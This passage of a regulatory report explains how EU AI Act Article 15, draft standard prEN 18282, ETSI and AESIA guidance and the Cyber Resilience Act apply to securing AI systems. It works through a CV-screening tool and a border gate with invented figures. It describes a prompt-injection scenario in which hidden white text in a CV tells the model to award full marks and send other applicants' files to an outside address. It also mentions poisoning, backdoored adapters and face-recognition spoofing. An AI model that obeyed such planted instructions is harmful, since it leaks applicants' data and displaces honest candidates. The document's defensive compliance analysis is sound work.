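The draft has separate headings for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model. It also covers red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, and the events in a system's life cycle that trigger testing. One heading covers assumptions about what the attacker knows.

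An acceptance criterion is the result a system must achieve to pass a test. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the clause headed "Acceptance criteria" is less than a page long, so it can hardly contain thresholds for every type of system. In its brief, the Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard cannot mandate measures in advance for every system, and recommends that the standard set security objectives and explain how to verify them by testing.

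A provider can work out its own threshold with a simple division:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerable successes per year ÷ expected attempts per year

If a provider expects 100 attempts and would tolerate 5 successes, its threshold is 5%. The threshold determines how much testing the provider needs. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n attempts fail and that chance is 5% or less, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p.

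| Success rate to rule out | Test attempts needed, if all fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one attempt succeeds, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 93 attempts instead of 59. The provider also has to choose the test attacks carefully, because these numbers hold only if the attacks resemble real ones.

### When a technique is out of reach

Two of the four principles in the introduction to prEN 18282 are that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that conventional cybersecurity belongs in other standards. The provider of the CV tool therefore needs a different document for the tool's login page and servers. The draft is written for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

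The remaining principle gives providers the most freedom. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative if it justifies this in the technical documentation. Suppose the CV tool's provider has downloaded a language model and cannot inspect the text used to pre-train it. The provider might choose a publisher with a good record, check the file's cryptographic fingerprint, and deny the model access to any tool that could do serious damage. It would then explain in the documentation why it could not check the training data and what risk remains.

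A good reason for omitting a technique does not prove that the alternative is sufficient. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) analysed the Commission's original proposal for the Act. It agrees that measures elsewhere in a system can make up for a model that nobody knows how to secure, but adds that this may not always be possible. Some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies might therefore be unable to comply at all. Providers should take that possibility seriously, since otherwise they could justify almost any system by describing how hard it was to protect.

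The draft's last clause has the provider document every earlier step, from the circumstances to the tests, as well as the instructions for use. Judging by AESIA's guide, these instructions should include the attacks the system is exposed to, the controls in place, and an explanation of the warning indicators that non-specialists can understand. The instructions matter because a supermarket chain can do little with an alert about unusual scores unless someone has explained what to do next.

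### Fixed baselines and case-by-case judgement

A provider that doesn't want to wait for prEN 18282 can already use another European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and it is free to download. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle of AI systems. However, it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, and its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no corresponding EU directive or regulation.

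ETSI's standard has 13 principles, whose provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, it requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, log what the system and its users do, and prepare a plan for incidents. Developers who supply model components are required to publish cryptographic fingerprints for them. The standard only recommends independent security testing and keeping a log of changes to system prompts. Such a log might have helped to establish who changed Grok's instructions.

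Fixed requirements are useful because they don't depend on a provider's estimate of its own risk. Under ETSI's standard, for example, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job. This limit would apply to an internal assistant like the one in the Binance theft even if the company had thought an attack through it very unlikely. People are bad at estimating the likelihood of attacks they haven't thought of, so a provider should probably adopt basic measures like this one before it assesses its risks.

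But a baseline that suits every AI system cannot be demanding enough for the most dangerous ones. ETSI requires security testing but does not specify what success rate for attacks would be too high. It also lets companies that run AI systems choose controls for the risks they have identified based partly on cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". They may use a poorly documented component if they can justify the decision (for instance, because no other supplier exists) and take measures to reduce the risk.

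The Spanish guide is more like a catalogue that pairs specific vulnerabilities with technical controls, and the provider selects the controls that fit its system. One example is a system that recognises employees' faces to record attendance at work. Someone could wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the system mistake them for a colleague, so AESIA suggests a particular method for detecting such inputs, along with regular attack tests. In a second example, applicants for public aid fill in a form. Most of their answers are numbers or choices from a list, so the provider can reject values outside the expected range.

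A small provider will find such a list easier to use than an abstract requirement to manage risk, but lists go out of date. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken defensive distillation, one of the guide's suggested defences, by 2017. The tables of controls also omit prompt injection, although AESIA refers readers to a separate list of risks for language models. The guide requires warning indicators to have clear thresholds, but leaves the provider to set them.

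| Source | Same for every system | Depends on the case |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Basic practices, such as an inventory, logs and security tests | Controls for the risks identified, partly by cost |
| AESIA | A method for finding vulnerabilities and assigning controls | Which controls to use, and the thresholds |
| CEN-CENELEC (prEN 18282) | The order of steps, the attacks to consider and the records to keep | The measures and probably the thresholds |
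| Joint Research Centre (2023) | A risk assessment of the whole system | Nearly all the measures, and whether compliance is possible |

These approaches are compatible. A provider could start with ETSI's basic practices, follow the steps in prEN 18282, and use AESIA's tables to check for omissions. None of them gives a figure for acceptable risk.

### The CV tool: many attempts, limited harm

All the figures in this example and the next are invented.

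The CV tool receives 50,000 applications a year for 500 vacancies, and 250 of the applications (0.5%) are crafted to raise their score. If 40% of these succeed, attackers alter 100 rankings a year. If the provider reduces the success rate to 5%, that number falls to about 12. A successful attack typically displaces one honest applicant from a shortlist. This is unfair, and that person may miss out on a job, but the employer can correct it if someone notices before the interviews.

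The provider could begin by flagging text that a recruiter cannot see. Suppose this catches 200 of the 250 crafted CVs. The other 50 use visible instructions or tricks that the check misses, and if 40% of them succeed, they alter 20 rankings. Switching to a more resistant model, against which an average of 5% of crafted CVs succeed, would reduce this to two or three. But the attackers who get past the first check may well be more skilful than average, and if 20% of them fool the new model, they alter 10 rankings.

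A recruiter could then read every shortlisted CV and skip the rest, because an applicant has to reach the shortlist to get an interview. With ten names per vacancy and three minutes per CV, this takes 250 hours a year, compared with 2,500 hours for reading all 50,000 CVs.

If the check wrongly flags 0.5% of honest CVs, or about 250 a year, and the tool rejects them automatically, the check harms more people than the 100 false rankings it was supposed to prevent. The provider should therefore send flagged applications to a recruiter.

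The provider should also restrict the addresses the tool can write to, even if attacks rarely succeed, because a single leak could expose thousands of applicants.

### The border gate: few attempts, grave harm

An automatic border gate might compare travellers' faces with their passport photos and also search a watch list of wanted people. The watch list affects its legal classification. A gate that only confirmed that travellers matched their passports would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III makes exceptions for verifying identity and travel documents.

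Five million people a year pass through the gates, and 20 of them try to deceive the system. Some wear masks, and others carry a passport whose photo blends two people's faces so that it matches both. If 40% of these attempts succeed, eight people get through each year. A 5% success rate might be tolerable for the CV tool, but here it would still mean that one possibly dangerous person crosses the border every year.

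Suppose the provider and the border authority would accept one successful attempt in ten years. With 20 attempts a year, the success rate must be no higher than 0.5%. Demonstrating this takes 598 test attempts, all of which must fail. Testing the CV tool to its 5% threshold takes 59 attempts, which software can run in minutes. At the gate, volunteers have to walk up to a camera wearing masks or carrying specially made photos. At ten minutes per attempt, the gate test takes about 100 hours, not counting the time to make the masks.

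However, the gate can tolerate far more false alarms. If a detector for masks and blended photos wrongly stops 0.5% of travellers, officers have to check 25,000 honest people a year, or about 68 a day. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people stopped would be an attacker. But each check takes only two minutes and the honest traveller then continues, whereas an applicant rejected by mistake may never find out about the error.

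The two providers also differ in how much they can learn once the system is in use. If the employer rechecks a random 4% of applications, it should find about ten crafted CVs a year, enough to estimate roughly how common they are. If border officers recheck a random 1% of the travellers whom the gate has accepted, they have a 1% chance of catching each successful attacker. If one attacker succeeds each year, the officers would catch one every 100 years on average. The gate's provider therefore can't count on experience to correct a mistaken estimate, and has to do more testing beforehand against stronger attackers.

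| Kind of measure | CV tool | Border gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict e-mail to approved addresses | Accept only photos with a valid signature from the passport's chip |
| Detect | Flag hidden text and recheck a sample of applications | Check every traveller for masks and blended photos |
| Respond | Hold the application for a recruiter | Keep the gate shut and call an officer |
| Resolve | Rescore the vacancy before interviews | Trace earlier crossings with the same passport and alert the police |
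| Control | Have a recruiter read all shortlisted CVs | Send anyone who resembles a person on the watch list to an officer |

### What no formula settles

The calculations assume a tolerable number of successes. Neither the Act nor the public parts of prEN 18282 gives a basis for accepting 12 displaced applicants a year but not 100. It is also unclear whether to count them per employer or across all employers. If the provider sells the CV tool to 40 employers of the same size, 12 altered rankings at each add up to 480 a year. Each employer could reasonably consider its own share small. The provider is responsible for the whole system, so it should probably use the larger number, but that would hold a popular product to a stricter standard than an identical one with fewer customers.

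The people who would be harmed have no part in this decision. A provider could at least ask some of them, or publish the success rate it considers acceptable so that customers and applicants can object.

The type of attacker a provider assumes can matter even more. Suppose a text that fools the CV tool appears on a job-seekers' forum. The share of crafted applications rises from 0.5% to 5%, and their success rate from 5% to 40%. Attackers now alter 1,000 rankings a year instead of 12, although the product has not changed. A provider that tests only against amateurs will miss this risk. For the CV tool, it seems reasonable to assume an attacker who has read the published research and can practise on a free trial. For the border gate, the provider should assume a well-funded group with a copy of the model, because a state or a criminal organisation might be willing to pay for one.

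How far cost may influence the choice of measures is also uncertain. Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of the NIS 2 Directive require organisations to take the cost of implementation into account, but Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not mention cost. A provider could argue that cost is one of the "relevant circumstances", and the words "reasonably attainable" in prEN 18282 might also allow for it. An authority could answer that the legislators deliberately left cost out, since they had included it in the other two laws, and that Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. The authority's argument seems stronger for measures against serious harm, but requiring a provider to spend millions to prevent one more false ranking would be absurd.

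Even if the law allows a provider to consider cost, the measures it adopts can depend on the order in which it assesses them. Suppose flagging hidden text costs €10,000 a year and the more resistant model costs €50,000. If the provider assesses flagging first, flagging prevents 80 false rankings at €125 each, and adding the model prevents another 17 or 18 at about €2,900 each. If it assesses the model first, the model prevents 87 or 88 at about €570 each, and adding flagging prevents ten more at €1,000 each. In either order, the two measures together have the same total cost and leave two or three false rankings. But a provider that refused to pay more than €2,000 per false ranking prevented would adopt only flagging if it assessed flagging first, and both measures if it assessed the model first.

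## How compliance is shown and who carries which part

A provider that has chosen and tested its measures still has to show that they meet Article 15(5). The AI Act makes this easier for providers that follow a harmonised standard, obtain a cybersecurity certificate, or comply with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's security law for digital products. A provider can instead rely on its own technical documentation alone, but it then has to justify every measure itself.

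For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses the system itself before sale, with no outside check. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the system meets the law. The provider's choice of how to show compliance therefore matters most if an authority later asks for the evidence.

### Standards and certificates

Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out conventional security, so following it would create no presumption about stolen passwords, even after the Commission has cited it. Evidence can also overturn the presumption, so an authority could act if the CV tool fully met the standard but still obeyed every hidden instruction. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt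 common specifications, which have a similar legal effect.

Under Article 42(2), a certificate issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act creates a presumption with the same limits. EUCC, the EU's existing scheme for products, builds on an older international method for evaluating products such as smart cards. An EUCC certificate for the chip that stores a border gate's encryption keys would not be evidence that the gate can recognise a mask.

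No certification scheme for AI systems appears to exist yet. In January 2026 the Commission proposed simpler procedures and a default 12-month period for developing a scheme, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. Even on that timetable, a scheme started now would be ready only around the time Article 15 begins to apply.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

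The CRA covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software products and any remote data processing that they need in order to work. It places its main duties on the manufacturer, who is roughly the AI Act's provider. Under Article 12(1) of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

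- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of that annex.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The rule does not cover accuracy and robustness, so the AI Act still requires the provider of the CV tool to deal with badly scanned CVs.

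In 2026 Parliament and the Council copied this rule into the AI Act. The new Article 42(3), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, refers to "the conditions laid down in Article 12(1)" of the CRA without restating them. According to Recital 19 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the aim was to make the link between the two laws more visible, and their interplay "should not be affected". The route is therefore no easier than before.

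#### Is ordinary product security enough?

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the rule as if the first two conditions were sufficient. On this reading, a provider that secures its product as the CRA requires has automatically met the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This reading has some merit, because legislators normally write such rules to spare companies from proving the same thing twice, and a provider that must still demonstrate the Article 15 level seems to gain little.

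But this reading leaves the third condition with no function. Article 12(1) joins the conditions with "and", and Article 42(3) requires all of them. Recital 19 also repeats that the rule applies only to the extent that the declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. The verbs support the stricter reading too, because a certified system is "presumed" to comply, whereas a system that takes the CRA route is "deemed" to comply, which lawyers usually treat as harder to overturn. It would be odd to give the stronger protection to a provider that had never considered attacks on its model.

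Suppose the CV tool has encrypted storage, careful access controls and timely updates, but 40% of CVs with hidden instructions get a false score. If the first two conditions were enough, the provider could argue that the tool met Article 15. The third condition requires the provider to show that a 40% success rate for these attacks is acceptable, which it could hardly do.

The two readings differ less if the provider assesses its risks properly under the CRA. Recital 77 of the AI Act says that this assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recital 51 of the CRA says almost the same. These recitals matter because the CRA's definition of cybersecurity risk, like the one in prEN 18282, might leave out a displaced applicant.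 However, recitals are not binding, so a provider that ignored them would be easier to challenge under the third condition than under the first two.

Even under the stricter reading, the provider avoids some duplicate work. The CRA allows its cybersecurity risk assessment to be part of the assessment that the AI Act requires, and the AI Act's conformity procedure normally covers both laws. The provider also signs a single declaration. Because this declaration is usually short, the technical documentation behind it will have to demonstrate compliance by setting out the attacks considered, the tests and their results. A declaration that only listed conventional security standards would not be enough.

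The European Commission has not settled how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap. Its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) has entries on nine other EU laws but none on the AI Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, reports that later guidance may deal with the overlap.

Some products that the CRA lists as "important", such as biometric readers for access control, or on a shorter list as "critical", need a stricter check. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product itself, the CRA's procedure applies to the cybersecurity part of the assessment. An outside body must then assess a biometric reader unless the provider has fully applied a suitable standard or certification scheme. The border gate might fall under this rule, depending on whether its core function matches the category.

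### What the CRA's requirements reach

Part I of Annex I begins with a general requirement that the level of cybersecurity be appropriate to the risks. It then lists 13 more specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. The table gives those that matter most for attacks on a model, with examples for the CV tool.

| CRA requirement | Example for the CV tool | AI-specific attacks it reaches |
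|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised access | Separate logins for recruiters and engineers | Poisoning by an intruder |
| Protect the integrity of data, programs and settings | Check the model file's fingerprint and log changes to the system prompt | Tampering with the model or training data |
| Protect the confidentiality of data | Encrypt files and limit what the model can reveal | Extraction of training data |
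| Keep essential functions available | Limit the length of the model's answers | Inputs that tie up the model |
| Limit the attack surface and the impact of incidents | Allow e-mail only to approved addresses | Leaks caused by prompt injection |

The specific requirements fit adversarial examples badly. When an applicant uploads a CV with hidden instructions, nobody has broken in or altered a file. The false score comes from the model's normal processing of the text. Poisoned web pages are similar, because the attacker altered them before they became part of any product. The general requirement can cover both attacks, but only if the provider includes them in its risk assessment.

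One item on the list, the CRA's ban on manufacturers selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, could cause trouble for any product built on a language model. The CRA defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility", and every provider of a tool that reads strangers' documents knows by now that language models are susceptible to prompt injection. Taken literally, the ban might keep the CV tool off the market.

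That would probably go too far, since the CRA counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. A provider can change those conditions, for example by removing the tool's e-mail function. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance accepts that some risk always remains, but allows products to be sold only if the provider has dealt with the risks sufficiently. If no available measure does so, the provider may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a tool that kept giving top scores to cheats might have to stop ranking candidates.

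The guidance also says that manufacturers must not judge risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. ETSI's baseline standard, by contrast, lets companies choose some controls according to their risk tolerance. A provider that takes the CRA route will therefore find it harder to argue that a measure was too expensive.

Part II of the annex deals with vulnerabilities found later. Manufacturers must test regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, give people an address for reporting them, and publish information about the ones they have fixed. They must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. Such a list would have helped a company check whether it was using LiteLLM when attackers tampered with that library.

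It is less clear whether the language model belongs on the list. The CRA defines a component as software or hardware, and software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. A lawyer could dispute whether a model's parameters, which are numbers, count as code. The provider should still list the model and its exact version, because it may need to identify which customers have a poisoned version.

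### High-risk systems outside the CRA

A CV tool that recruiters use only through a web browser probably cannot take the CRA route. The Commission's FAQs state that standalone software offered as an online service is not itself a covered product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* likewise says, based on the July guidance, that an app users download and install is covered, while software they only access remotely is not. Taylor Wessing had given cloud-based recruiting software as an example of a product to which both laws apply, but the later guidance suggests otherwise. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says authorities can be expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

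Whether the CRA applies to a tool can depend on how its provider delivers it. If the supermarket chain installs the software on its own servers, the CRA applies. It also applies if recruiters install a desktop program that depends on the provider's cloud service, because that service then counts as remote data processing.

In a third, more awkward arrangement, the desktop program might send each CV to a language model run by another company. Under the CRA, a cloud service is not part of the product if somebody else designs and develops it outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The CRA would then cover the provider's product except for the component that reads the hidden instructions. To satisfy the third condition of Article 12(1), the provider would still have to show that the whole system, including the outside model, reached the Article 15 level.

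The CRA also leaves out tools that a company builds for its own use, because it covers only products supplied on the market. The AI Act does cover systems that an organisation puts into service for itself. If the chain's IT department builds the CV tool and nobody else gets a copy, Article 15 applies but the CRA does not.

The CRA excludes medical devices because the EU's medical device laws already contain cybersecurity requirements. An AI system that assists surgeons must therefore meet Article 15 directly, and the provider shows this through the medical device assessment. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit for such products. The CRA also excludes most road vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment.

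An online service remains a target, since an upload page open to the whole internet is easier to reach than software on a company's own network. Larger cloud providers have security duties under the NIS 2 Directive, but these cover the company's networks and operations, and meeting them creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The provider of the browser version will have to show compliance through a standard, a certificate or its own evidence.

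### Two start dates, nine days apart

Article 15 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and most of the CRA from 11 December. For the installed version of the CV tool, the result depends on when the provider first supplies that version:

| First supplied | Does Article 15 apply? | Do the CRA's security requirements apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design | Only after a substantial modification |
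| 2 to 10 December 2027 | Yes | Only after a substantial modification |
| From 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |

A provider that launches during the nine-day gap could meet the CRA's requirements voluntarily, but it is doubtful whether the provider could issue a declaration under a law that did not yet apply to the product. It should plan to prove compliance with Article 15 directly, though waiting until 11 December would be simpler.

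Upgrading an old version does not necessarily let a provider use the CRA route either. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product from before the CRA's start date does not have to make the whole product comply. Article 12(1) makes no allowance for partial compliance, so a provider that updated only part of its tool could not rely on it.

The dates work differently for hardware. The AI Act's exemption for older systems covers a type or model, so new copies of an old design can benefit from it. The CRA applies to each product when it goes on the market, even one made in series. Suppose a company first sells a border gate in 2026 and builds another to the same design in 2028. The new gate must meet the CRA, but unless the design changes significantly, Article 15 will not apply until August 2030, the final date for systems that public authorities use. Until then,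 the CRA's risk assessment would be the main legal reason to protect the gate against attacks on its face recognition.

For systems that are high-risk under product safety law, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028, so the CRA comes almost eight months earlier.

### Dividing the work

The provider is responsible for the whole system, including parts it bought or downloaded. A supplier's mistake is no defence to a charge under Article 15(5), although the provider may be able to recover its losses from the supplier. The Act gives the provider some help in getting what it needs from others.

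#### Suppliers of models and components

Article 25(4) requires the provider and each supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of things a supplier might deliver. For the CV tool, the agreement might oblige the model's supplier to describe the model's training data, give notice before changing the model, and help investigate attacks.

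Open-source suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public are exempt from Article 25(4), so they do not need an agreement with the provider. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. It does cover the volunteers behind an open-source library and somebody who uploads a small adapter that only recognises prompt injection. Article 25(4) therefore does not help the provider if an attacker has planted a backdoor in such an adapter.

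In theory, the publisher of a downloadable general-purpose model needs an agreement with the provider. It is hard to see how this would work when thousands of companies have downloaded the model without contacting the publisher. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough, but the provider would have little chance to negotiate them.

The CRA requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over every component they integrate, including free ones. Under Recital 34, this can include checking a component's CE marking and history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, or running additional tests. These checks suit ordinary software, but a backdoored model could pass all of them.

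Anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, as the supermarket chain would if it adapted a general office assistant to rank applicants. Under the amended Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious software company will put this restriction in its terms of use, and a customer that ignores it takes on all the duties of a provider without the right to assistance.

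#### Providers of the most powerful models

Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate and attack their own models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

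This should make it harder to steal or tamper with the model the CV tool runs on. It does much less for the finished tool, because the model's provider doesn't know the tool's system prompt or which functions the model can call. An intruder could also change a score in the tool's database without touching the model. Many smaller models fall below the threshold, including some that a company would choose so it could run them on its own servers.

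#### Deployers

Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to use the tool according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. The CRA requires products to let users opt out of security logging, but using this option would not release an employer from its duty under the AI Act. The provider should keep the two kinds of log separate so that switching off one does not erase the other.

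If the chain has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. The chain does not have to redesign the tool, but replacing the language model on its own initiative could count as a substantial modification and make the chain the provider.

### One vulnerability after the sale

Suppose that in 2028 a provider has sold the installed version of the CV tool to 40 employers. One Monday, a recruiter at the supermarket chain sees a weak candidate at the top of a list and finds white text in the candidate's CV. The text contains instructions for the model to award full marks and send other applicants' files to an outside address. The mail log shows that the tool sent the files.

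The chain stops using the tool, saves the logs and tells the provider. Because personal data has leaked, the chain also has to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning about the breach.

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the provider should already have a system for collecting information on how its product performs in use. Its engineers repeat the attack on a test copy and confirm by noon on Tuesday that it works. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer becomes "aware" under the CRA once it is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability. The provider therefore has until noon on Wednesday to send an early warning and until noon on Friday to send a fuller notification. Both go through a shared platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity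 agency.

The CRA also requires the provider to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. On Tuesday, the provider should tell all 40 employers to switch off outgoing mail, because the same text may already be in their inboxes.

On Thursday the provider releases an update that lets the tool write only to approved addresses. Under the CRA, the update must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features, so that customers can get the fix without accepting a redesigned product. The final report is due 14 days after the update becomes available. Article 20 of the AI Act also requires the provider to correct a system immediately if it does not conform to the Act, and to withdraw, disable or recall it if correction fails.

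The leak may also be a "serious incident" under Article 73 of the AI Act, a term that includes breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights such as data protection. The provider must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a probable link to its system, and in any case within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

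| Law | What triggers the report | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Somebody is exploiting a vulnerability | Provider to response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| GDPR | Personal data has leaked | Employer to data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI Act | A serious incident has occurred | Provider to market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days |

If the hidden text had only raised the applicant's score, there would have been no leak to report. It is also doubtful that displacing another candidate would count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A report under the CRA would depend on whether the applicant was a "malicious actor", an awkward term that also appears in Recital 76 of the AI Act. Providers may therefore report this kind of attack least, even though it is probably the most common.

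Reporting false scores is also difficult because the provider may never be able to fix the weakness completely. If each new wording of a hidden instruction counts as a separate vulnerability, the provider could be sending early warnings every week. If they all exploit one vulnerability, the model's tendency to follow text in documents, a single report might cover them for years. Mondaq adds that manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before the reporting duty began in September 2026, so a provider could argue that it had long known about hidden text in CVs. Reporting each method that defeats the existing safeguards would be more sensible, but the CRA does not specify this.

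The CRA does not require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing, so Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak if nobody had used it in an attack, though it would still have had to fix the flaw. Tampering with a product's releases, as in the Amazon Q case, can count as a "severe incident". The first two reports then have the same deadlines as for an exploited vulnerability, and the final report is due within a month of the second.

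The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and it covers products sold before that date. A provider with an installed CV tool on the market today must therefore report actively exploited vulnerabilities, more than a year before it has to comply with Article 15. The provider of the browser version has no such duty under the CRA, although NIS 2 may require it to report significant incidents.

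Thursday's update stops the leak but not the false scores, so the provider might next replace the language model with a more resistant one. Under the CRA, a security update that only reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification. The AI Act has a separate test, based on factors including whether the provider foresaw the change in its original assessment and whether the change affects compliance. A new model could alter the accuracy of every ranking, so the provider may have to assess the system again. It can reduce this burden by describing in the first assessment how it will choose and test replacement models.

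The provider also has to add the attack to its tests. Orrick notes that, under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers must check whether new threats require new tests, so repeating the same ones at intervals is not enough. This duty lasts for the product's support period, which the CRA sets at five years or more unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Article 15(1) of the AI Act, by contrast, requires appropriate security throughout the system's lifecycle. If the supermarket chain is still using the tool in its seventh year, the provider may no longer have to fix new vulnerabilities under the CRA, but it could still have to under the AI Act.
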